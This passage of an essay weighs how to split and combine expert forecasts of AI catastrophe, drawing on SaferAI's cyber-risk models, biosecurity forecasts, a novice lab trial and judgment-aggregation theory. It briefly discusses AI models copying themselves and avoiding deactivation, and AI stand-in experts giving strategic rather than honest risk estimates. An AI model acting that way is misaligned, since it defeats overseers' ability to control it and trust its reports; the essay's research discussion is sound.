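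The same review suggested a quick test in which four forecasters would divide 70 yes-or-no questions among themselves, spend 20 minutes on each, and choose at random whether to split it. They could finish in under six hours. One reader replied that splitting might help only because it makes people think for longer, so the unsplit forecasts would need the same amount of effort.

In a later version of the review, niplav (2024) was more favourable, calling decomposition "unreasonably effective, despite good counter-arguments". Results from AI forecasters also provide some support. Language models answered questions about real events significantly better when they used a strategy of splitting them into parts. Splitting also helped the system that Chen, Lee and colleagues built to predict the side effects of training, though that system didn't multiply the probabilities of a chain of events. In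 both cases the forecasters could learn the right answers within months.

None of the experiments on people tested partial deference. Each person answered every part herself, so the results show whether one person does better by splitting a problem, not whether a listener does better by sending the parts to different experts. MacGregor and Armstrong suggested that forecasters could send the parts to different experts, but didn't test this. The participants also used splits that the researchers had prepared. In 1975 Armstrong and his colleagues compared 11 people who made their own splits with 11 who received one. Those who made their own did worse on both problems, but the difference was not statistically significant.

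### Checks to run on the product

The simplest check is to ask each person for an overall probability before showing them the steps, then compare it with the product of their answers. If the two differ, the listener can work out which answer would have to change. Suppose she has adopted the superforecasters' six medians but also accepts their direct estimate of 1%. Raising the fifth answer from 5% to 24% would bring the product to 1%. Raising any other answer alone, even to 100%, would not be enough. She should look at the fifth premise again, and if 24% seems much too high, give up the 1% instead.

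She can test whether a political scientist is really assuming the first four premises by presenting them as a news story. She might say, "It is 2055. Last year AI systems that their owners couldn't control did more than $1 trillion of damage, and companies are still using similar systems. What else do you think has happened, and how likely is it that nearly everyone will have permanently lost power by 2070?" If the probability is much higher than the one she got before, the political scientist was probably picturing the present when giving the earlier answer.

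The listener should also change the number of steps. The last three premises can be combined into one question about how likely a catastrophe is by 2070 if APS systems are feasible, people want them, and safe ones are much harder to build. Carlsmith's separate answers imply about 25%, and the superforecasters' imply 0.5%. If someone who gave answers like the superforecasters' says 5% to the combined question, changing the number of steps has changed their total by a factor of ten. The listener doesn't yet know which answer is better, but she knows that neither is precise.

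MacGregor and Armstrong recommend against splitting a question if people disagree more about the parts than about the whole. Carlsmith's fourth premise looks bad on this test, since the superforecasters' first-round answers to it ranged from 0.001% to 100%. When answers to a part vary this much, the listener should find out whether people understood the question in the same way before she multiplies anything by the median.

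Finally, a listener should decide how she would respond to a group's answer before she hears it. Carlsmith admits that he would have become more worried if the superforecasters' numbers had been higher than his, so he thinks he has to become at least somewhat less worried now that they are lower. Suppose the listener's own estimate is 5%, and she thinks there is a 25% chance that a new panel will give a higher one, in which case she would move to 8%. To be consistent, she must plan to move to 4% if the panel's estimate is lower, because 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 4% = 5%.

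## Risk estimates that give each step to different experts

Nuclear risk analysts combined answers from several kinds of specialist long before anyone did so for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the best-known early example, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. The study estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant, an event too rare to measure directly.

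The analysts used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree, like the one Fischhoff and his colleagues used for a car that won't start, works back from an accident to the failed parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of reactor operation, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in 10. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance per year of a radioactive release. Three engineers could supply the three numbers, each knowing little about the others' work.

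The total covers only the failures on the diagram. Operators might, for example, cause a release by mistakenly switching off the cooling once in 100,000 years. If nobody thought to include this, the true risk is about 11 times the calculated one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how well such methods suit AI. They think the methods work well for machines with well-understood parts. AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail without their output looking wrong, so their failures are much harder to list in advance.

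### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has adapted the nuclear approach to AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

| Step | What the team did for cyberattacks | Whose knowledge it needs |
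|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept nine combinations | Security specialists |
| 2. Break each into parameters | Separated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker each year, chance of success, and damage per success | Security specialists |
| 3. Set a baseline without AI | Used crime statistics and past cases | Security specialists |
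| 4. Pick indicators | Chose two benchmarks of hacking ability | Builders and others who test AI systems |
| 5. Map scores to parameters | Asked how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task | Both |
| 6. Combine | Ran a simulation | Statisticians |

The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. In one, a criminal gang breaks into a small business, steals its data, locks its computers and demands a ransom. The team divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use. They left out any tactic the attack could succeed without, just as Carlsmith's chain must leave out optional steps.

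Much of the baseline data was two or three years old, from before criminals used AI widely. To test whether expert reviewers would notice mistakes, the team sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of them falsified, and warned him that some might be false. He questioned all three, though he said only that two of them seemed a little high. For the step where attackers get their own code to run, the team's real estimate was 50%, the false one was 85%, and he suggested 60%. This is some evidence that reviewers catch large errors, but it comes from one reviewer who knew to look for them.

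The fourth step uses the knowledge of people who build AI, in the form of test scores. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. When the team ran its simulations in October 2025, it took the best scores to be 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Neither benchmark measures skill at tricking an employee into giving away a password, which several of the scenarios depend on.

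At the fifth step, the team asked security specialists to imagine that a certain task was the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a gang with full access to that system would be to succeed at a given step. Each specialist answered for five tasks of increasing difficulty. The question needs both kinds of knowledge, because the specialist has to infer what else the system could do before judging how much it would help a criminal. An engineer could make that inference and pass it on to the specialist, but the team didn't divide the question this way.

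### How the ranges reach the total

Each specialist gave four numbers for every parameter: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. A computer turns these into a curve that shows which values are more likely. It then picks one specialist at random, draws a value from each of that person's curves, and multiplies the values to get the damage. Repeating this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how likely each level of damage is.

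A simplified example shows why this is better than multiplying the best guesses. Suppose a specialist's curves have only three values each:

| | Low (25% of draws) | Best guess (50%) | High (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $2 million | $5 million |

The best guesses multiply to $40 million a year. The total could be as low as $5 million or as high as $300 million, but each extreme requires three unlikely draws at once, which happens in one of 64 repeats. The average is about $56 million, which is above $40 million because the high values lie further from the best guesses than the low ones do. In about 19% of repeats, the damage is $100 million or more.

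Drawing all the values from one specialist at a time keeps each person's answers together, which avoids the distortion that came from multiplying the superforecasters' medians. This works only because the same people answer every question. Someone who sends each step to a different expert has to guess how correlated the experts' errors are.

The ranges cover the specialists' uncertainty about averages but not the possibility of a single attack far worse than usual. Murray and colleagues say this omission probably makes their totals too low when rare disasters cause much of the damage, and they recommend estimating such disasters separately.

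Like the nuclear analysts, they had to deal with failures that nobody had listed. If attackers have a 30% chance of entering a network by deceiving an employee and an independent 20% chance of entering through a software flaw, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Analysts normally add a term for unlisted routes. They set this term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they had not found every route. Giving unlisted routes a 10% chance would raise the total from 44% to about 50%.

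### Language models as stand-in experts

Few people understand both AI and the crime or weapon in question. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario alone, over weeks or months. They made a second round of estimates after a discussion led by superforecasters.

The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. It told the model to answer as five invented specialists, such as one who tests companies' defences by simulating attacks. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

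The team compared human experts with experts simulated by Claude on the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply in the total. If Claude's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human figures, its total would be an eighth of the human total. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

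The gap doesn't show that Claude was wrong, since nobody knows the true figure. The human experts also made mistakes. One apparently ignored the baseline, and their estimate for criminals with AI was a third of the figure for criminals without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The comparison covers only one scenario, so even agreement would not have shown that Claude could replace specialists on other scenarios, such as state espionage.

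### What the cyber estimates showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher when attackers had the best AI systems of 2025 than when they had none. The largest proportional increase was for amateurs sending fraudulent emails, because AI can write personal messages and gather information about the targets. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than skilled attackers in these estimates. If AI systems could solve every task on both benchmarks, the estimated damage would be significantly higher still.

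In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the estimated damage fell. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average. The narrower ranges come from a flaw in how Claude filled them in, so the fall is not good evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

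The authors advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree. A security specialist who thinks the estimated number of gangs is too high or the estimated ransoms are too low can change that estimate and leave the rest.

### Forecasting an epidemic if AI reaches a capability

Biology gives a clearer test, because researchers have since measured two of the things experts forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated when AI would reach certain capabilities and what the risk would be if it did.

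The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but the Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

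The experts answered two questions that need different knowledge. Biologists can judge what an attacker would do with better advice, but they had no special evidence on how fast AI would improve. A reader could therefore replace their predicted dates with the measurement and keep their 1.5% estimate of the risk if AI has the capability.

A later survey gives a reason to be cautious about the earlier experts' estimates. Beginning in August 2025, after o3 had passed the test, the Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely an outbreak in 2028 was that killed 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Their median was still 0.3%, although this definition covers more events than the earlier one. If they had known about o3's result and agreed with the earlier experts about what it meant, their median should have been closer to 1.5%. The mix of respondents was different,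 and some may not have known the result. But experts may also judge a capability to be more dangerous when they imagine it than after it arrives.

The earlier participants also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The two measures would remove about 90% of the increase in risk. But the biologists were assuming that the measures were in place. That leaves engineers to judge whether AI companies can build such restrictions, and people who study governments to judge whether countries would pass such laws.

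### What happened when novices tried the laboratory work

The 1.5% depends on a link between answering questions about experiments and helping people carry them out. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, examined part of this link in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 novices eight weeks, laboratory materials and minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity restrictions removed. The groups had similar laboratory backgrounds, with average scores of 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30.

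The main outcome was the share who completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Only 5.2% of those with language models finished all three, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare these results with forecasts made beforehand by the 77 people in the later survey:

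| Median forecast of success | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the largest errors, although laboratory work with viruses is their field. They get feedback on their own experiments and their trained colleagues' work, but rarely on what complete beginners can do without a teacher. Anyone who had relied on them because of their job title would have expected far too many novices to succeed. The ranking is less clear for how much AI would help. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. Both were too high, but the virologists were closer. There were only 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, and the differences between groups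 were not statistically significant.

The trial was also small for a task that so few people complete, with about four successes in one group and five in the other. If the true success rate for novices with language models were 10%, a group of 77 would still have four or fewer successes about one time in ten. The result rules out the 27% that the median forecaster expected, but not a modest benefit. Newer models might also help more.

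Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of difficult biology questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with language models. Scores improved on every benchmark except one that asked for long answers about virology. An estimate of laboratory success based only on these scores would have missed the practical difficulty of the work.

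This weakens one argument linking the Virology Capabilities Test to epidemic risk, that AI could turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about how much AI helps people with laboratory skills troubleshoot failed experiments, which is closer to what the test measures.

After learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated what the risk would be if the trial were repeated with newer models and 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in the laboratory would only roughly double their estimate of the risk, because an attacker would need much more than three laboratory skills.

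Parry and colleagues note that the forecasts were much closer together in the second survey. By then, participants had seen one another's forecasts and the result, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the new figure is right.

### What remains unvalidated

Murray is a lead author of both the workshop report and SaferAI's papers, so the report's criticisms come partly from people who build these estimates. One criticism is that most such estimates treat their parameters as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, and ignoring such links can make the overall estimate badly wrong, as it did for the steps that shared a cause in Carlsmith's chain. But measuring every link takes a lot of work, because five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45.

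SaferAI's method deals with part of this. Specialists estimate each step of an attack assuming the previous one succeeded, and their answers for different steps depend on the same benchmark scores. But the method doesn't link an attack's chance of success to the number of people who attempt it, although easier crimes would probably attract more criminals.

A larger problem is that nobody has checked the totals against events. An insurer can compare a flood forecast with decades of floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and the estimates are meant to help prevent one. Even ordinary cyberattacks are hard to count, because victims hide them and criminals seldom disclose failed attempts. As criminals adopt AI, analysts will also lose the baseline of attacks made without it.

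Researchers can still test individual steps, as Active Site did. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before similar trials in cybersecurity, and they have already made one prediction that outsiders could check. In one scenario, once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each gang should carry out substantially more attacks that both steal data and lock computers, enough for the firms that track such gangs to notice. If the number didn't rise, that would be evidence against the estimate, though improving defences could also be the reason.

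The workshop participants disagreed about using language models as experts. Some wanted to test the idea because human specialists are so scarce, while others worried that little evidence supports it. The report also warns of circularity, since AI systems would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. As they become more capable, they might recognise the purpose of the questions and give answers that serve other goals. Claude's low estimates for ransomware aren't evidence of this, but an estimate alone doesn't show whether it is cautious or strategic.

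The report adds that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. This matters more for some decisions than for others. Two risk models might estimate ransomware damage at $50 million and $500 million, but both show that better software updates would prevent more of it than staff training. A company choosing between the two measures could use either model, but a regulator trying to keep total damage below $100 million would need to know which estimate was right.

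## What an overall judgment may contain that the parts leave out

When a computer multiplies specialists' answers, as in SaferAI's method, a specialist may feel sure the total is wrong without knowing which answer caused the error. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had a similar problem. Their median direct answer was 1%, but their median answers to the six premises multiplied to 0.2%. People may make mistakes when they judge a whole claim at once, but they may also know something that none of the subquestions covered.

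### The argument from unstated knowledge

The case for trusting the overall judgment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts know more than they can put into words.
2. Some of this knowledge is about how the parts of a problem affect one another.
3. A list of subquestions covers only what its author thought to ask.
4. So an expert's judgment of the whole uses evidence that her answers to the parts leave out.

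People have unstated knowledge. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs may sense that one is going wrong before she can identify the cause, much as a fire commander may leave a building before he can say why. But Kahneman and Klein think such skill requires practice with quick feedback, and nobody has practised predicting AI catastrophes at all. Splitting a question also doesn't stop an expert from using her unstated knowledge, because she can answer a subquestion with a number and no reasons. The engineer's feel for training can still affect the total through her answer to Carlsmith's third premise. Splitting loses only the knowledge that doesn't belong to any single part.

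An overall judgment is most likely to add knowledge about how the parts interact. Suppose a listener asks a political scientist for the chance that people would fail to contain dangerous AI systems already in use. She thinks it is 40% if rival companies released the systems in a race, because no government would want to stop first, and 10% if one company released them by accident. She doesn't know which is likelier, so she weights them equally and answers 25%. The listener doesn't ask an engineer, because the question looks political. But the engineer thinks nine in ten such releases would come from a race, which would make the answer 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%.

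A listener who notices the problem can fix it by asking the engineer how the release would probably happen and passing the answer on to the political scientist. Conditional probabilities can in principle express anything an expert knows about how the parts interact, but the listener has to know which conditions to mention, and she may learn this only when an expert objects to the overall estimate.

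The limits of the author's list are a real problem, since Fischhoff's garage mechanics failed to notice missing branches. But someone who judges the whole claim directly also thinks of only some possibilities. An engineer who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe "by any route" might be picturing only one rogue system. She can still raise her estimate to allow for routes that haven't occurred to her, whereas a product of probabilities leaves them out unless someone adds a term.

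So the conclusion is partly right, but an overall judgment can also contain mood, loyalty and self-interest. Carlsmith's estimate varied with his mood. An engineer may find it awkward to say 1% if all her friends are alarmed, or 30% if her employer dislikes alarm. Such pressures affect answers to subquestions too, but outsiders can check those answers more easily. An economist can examine the claim that APS systems will be affordable, but not a 20% estimate for catastrophe given without its parts.

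### Three judges and two verdicts

A group's judgment of the whole can differ from its judgments of the parts even when every member can state all her reasons. The philosopher Christian List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, retells a court case that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is legally liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and he did it.

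| | The contract forbade the action | He did it | He is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the two conditions and applies the law, but not if it votes directly on liability. This is called the discursive dilemma.

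The votes on the conditions don't show which judges accept both. Suppose Judge 2 had accepted both conditions and Judge 3 neither. The vote on each condition would still be two to one, but a majority would find the defendant liable. The superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises likewise don't show how each forecaster's answers combined.

No clever voting rule removes the difficulty. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for claims connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following:

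- accept any combination of consistent individual opinions
- give everyone equal weight
- settle every claim by the same rule, using only people's opinions on that claim
- always reach a complete and consistent set of conclusions

Partial deference departs from equal weight because specialists' views count for more on their own subject. It also treats the main question differently from its parts, because the listener calculates the main answer from the answers to the parts.

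### Giving each premise to its own specialists

List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* examines a procedure very close to partial deference. In his example, a panel reports on air pollution. Some members judge whether particle levels in the air exceed a limit, and others judge whether exceeding it would significantly raise the risk of respiratory disease. Each subgroup takes a majority vote on its premise, and the panel derives its conclusion from the results.

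Members may become more reliable by concentrating on one question, but fewer people vote on each one, so individual errors cancel out less well. List calculates how much specialists must improve to make up for this. In a panel of 50 with two premises, members who are right 60% of the time need to reach only about 64%. In a panel of 52 with four premises, members who start at 75% need to reach about 91%, so dividing the work more finely can require much greater expertise.

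These results assume that people are right more often than not and make their errors independently, and neither assumption is safe for questions about AI catastrophe. Engineers from one company may make the same mistakes, and nobody has shown that any group is right more than half the time about whether governments could contain a disaster.

The procedure can also produce a conclusion that none of the specialists accepts. Suppose Judge 2 is the court's expert on contracts and Judge 3 its expert on evidence. Judge 2 says the contract forbade the action, Judge 3 says the defendant did it, and the court finds him liable, although both experts think he isn't. This is a good result if the judges are experts, because each rejects liability only on a point outside her own field. Otherwise, the court has combined two opinions that neither judge would combine. Similarly, a listener could combine the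 views of an engineer and a political scientist and conclude that the risk of catastrophe is high, although both of them think it is low.

The choice of premises also matters, because whoever makes it can change a group's conclusion even if no member's opinion changes. In List's pollution example, the panel members have the same pattern of opinions as the judges. If they vote on the particle level and on the link to disease, they conclude that residents face a higher risk. If they vote instead on the particle level and directly on the risk, they conclude that residents do not face a higher risk and that the link to disease is false.

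### When a vote on the whole does better

Two philosophers, Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare the methods using a university that grants tenure to lecturers who are good at both teaching and research. The department can vote separately on teaching and research, or it can vote once on tenure. Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that every voter is equally likely to be right on each question and that the voters' errors are independent. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, their formulas give these chances of a correct decision:

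| The candidate is good at | Separate votes | One vote on tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 42% | 30% |
| Only one | 77% | 85% |
| Neither | 88% | 93% |

A single vote on tenure rejects more candidates than separate votes on teaching and research, because anyone who votes yes to tenure has to think well of both. It is therefore right more often when the candidate doesn't deserve tenure. If half of all candidates are good at teaching and, independently, half are good at research, a single vote is right 73% of the time and separate votes 71%. If both proportions are 80%, a single vote is right 50% of the time and separate votes 55%.

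Separate votes are always more likely to reach the right answer for the right reasons, and they improve much more as voters are added. With 101 such voters and a candidate who is good at both, separate votes succeed about 96% of the time and a single vote almost never does, because each voter has only a 36% chance of approving both.

AI catastrophe seems to suit a single vote, since there are few experts, they are not very reliable on the later steps, and the outcome requires several things to happen. But the single vote gains its advantage by producing a "no" more often, sometimes for bad reasons. When the candidate is good at both, it gives the wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 58% for separate votes. If the question were whether a disaster was coming, a wrong "no" could do far more harm than a false alarm. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open how such harm should affect the choice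 between the two methods.

They also point out that separate votes reveal people's reasons, which might help if some voters are judging by private concerns. But a voter who opposes tenure can then vote against the candidate on teaching even if she thinks the teaching is good. An engineer who wants strict regulation might likewise exaggerate one answer.

The result of a vote can depend on how finely the group splits the question. Suppose four of ten experts think AI systems will seek power because of flaws in their training, four others think so because someone will build them to, and two accept neither claim. Separate votes on the two causes would reject both, six to four, but a vote on whether at least one cause will operate would pass, eight to two. Using probabilities avoids some of these problems because nobody has to turn a 45% into a "no", but it doesn't restore the information about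 who believes what.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the best evidence on whether disagreement about the overall risk comes from disagreement about its parts. The study brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given less than a 1% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

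The two groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online. Members of opposite groups also held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

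The debate explains little of even the small fall in the worried group's estimates. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could describe the other's case well, so ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, mostly questions that events would settle by 2030. The group made quick forecasts on 33 and spent longer on four. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a worried participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. If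 they didn't, Blake would stay near 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's own forecasts into a 22% chance that testers would find the abilities, so the expected gap is:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 percentage points

That is about one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, roughly 5% of the gap. The question narrows the disagreement mainly because Yael would worry less if the discovery were not made. A discovery would push the two further apart. The question would close more of the gap for other pairs, including 23% for one sceptic and one worried participant.

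Many popular topics did worse. Near-term economic growth would close less than 0.1% of the median pair's gap, and progress in AI coding would slightly widen it. The two groups roughly agreed about AI's long-run abilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But when the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the worried group's was 2045.

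Agreeing on a subquestion didn't always help, because people drew opposite conclusions from the same answer. The researchers asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said it would go up, eight said it would go down and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of more dangerous systems to come.

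The groups also started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. The worried group considered how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has led to the extinction of others, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents, and it put more trust in long theoretical arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" may explain part of the gap, along with factors unrelated to evidence.

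Evidence can be hard to separate from loyalty, as one finding suggests. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates. The Institute thinks the worried group would mostly be inferring that their peers had learned something, but people who simply follow their friends would give the same answer.

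### What 22 people can show

The study shows that informed people can understand each other's arguments, discuss them for weeks and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 150. It can't show how common such disagreements are, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly and seemed likely to cooperate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the worried participants, and these participants may have had friends and reading in common. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and none of the worried group were, so occupation and opinion are hard to separate. Perhaps few of the 22 participants were builders.

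It isn't unusual for a joint project to end without agreement, either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had worked on 13 projects with people they disagreed with. The most common result was a better understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. All of these projects were finished, so results across all such projects, including abandoned ones, may be worse.

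The figure of 5% may also make the parts look less important than they are. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The sceptics' expected changes therefore had to be small, whatever the questions. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to consider only one crux at a time, so their results leave out interactions between the parts. Ten cruxes together might close much more of the gap than any one of them, or hardly more if they all measured the same thing.

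### Whether an overall view is engineering knowledge

The two engineers discussed earlier both gave AI an 80% chance of outperforming people at nearly all work, but one put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other at 2%. If they know the same engineering, that knowledge can't explain why one estimate is 25 times the other, so a listener shouldn't treat either as what engineering implies.

But their agreement on near-term questions might hide differences in their engineering knowledge. One might have spent years making models faster and the other trying to make them honest. In the Institute's study, the median member of the worried group would lower their estimate from 25% to 8% if by 2030 someone built a capable language model that would never describe violence, whatever the input, and could support this with sound theory. Several said that the theory mattered most, because it would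 mean people had learned how such models work. Much of the group's worry was therefore a technical forecast about alignment, though a longer-range one than builders have a record of making.

A listener can put the same test to each engineer by asking what technical discovery would most change their overall estimate. If the alarmed engineer says that a reliable way to inspect a model's goals would lower hers from 50% to 15%, much of her view depends on a question that engineers can investigate. If the unconvinced engineer says that no technical result would raise his above 3%, his view probably rests on something else, such as confidence that governments would step in. He may be right about governments, but being an engineer gives his view on them no extra weight. A good record of predicting benchmark results wouldn't settle the matter either, because short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament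 had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

Worldviews contain claims that other specialists can examine. Biologists know how often the arrival of humans led to extinctions and which animals survived, and historians can say how quickly earlier societies collapsed. One worried participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. That person's overall judgment had included a factual claim about biology that nobody had listed as a subquestion.

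### Reconciling the two estimates

A listener can use any difference between an expert's overall probability and the product of her separate answers to look for missing evidence. Suppose an engineer says that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is 20%, but gives 80% for powerful systems being built, 50% for companies using unsafe ones, 40% for these causing a disaster, and 25% for people failing to contain it. Her separate answers multiply to 4%.

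The listener should first check that both numbers measure the same thing. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that definitely has a star on one side and may have stars on three more. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. An engineer might give the probability she can defend for each step, but the highest probability she can't rule out for the overall question.

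If that isn't the reason, the listener can ask about routes outside the four steps. The engineer says that 5 points of her 20% come from people deliberately misusing obedient systems, which the steps don't cover. That leaves 15% to compare with the 4% from the steps. Raising any one of the first three answers to 100% wouldn't close the gap, and the last would have to rise from 25% to 94%, a figure she thinks is absurd.

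She realises, however, that she answered the last question with today's systems in mind. By the time of a disaster, she says, companies would have put these systems into power grids and hospitals, where nobody could quickly switch them off. She raises her answer to 50%, which makes the product 8%. She also admits that a close colleague's resignation had frightened her, and that she can't justify anything above 8% for this route.

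| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the four steps | 4% | 8% |
| Misuse of obedient systems | 5% | 5% |
| Overall judgment | 20% | 13% |

Both estimates were wrong, so always trusting one of them would have kept an error. The listener still shouldn't adopt the engineer's 50%, because containing a disaster is mostly a political and practical matter. But she can accept the fact about power grids and hospitals and take it to a specialist in emergencies, who might raise his own answer from 10% to 20%. Combined with the engineer's first three answers, that would raise the total for this route from 1.6% to 3.2%.

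Sometimes the expert will find no reason but will still think the product is too low. The listener can ask her again a few weeks later, without reminding her of her earlier answer, to see how much of the difference came from her mood. The listener can also ask engineers at other companies, including some who think catastrophe is unlikely. If most of them also think the product is too low, the steps probably leave something out, and the listener should keep looking for it. If only the expert's close colleagues agree with her, the gap may come from shared loyalties. Until the listener knows the reason, she should report both numbers and say that she can't explain the difference.
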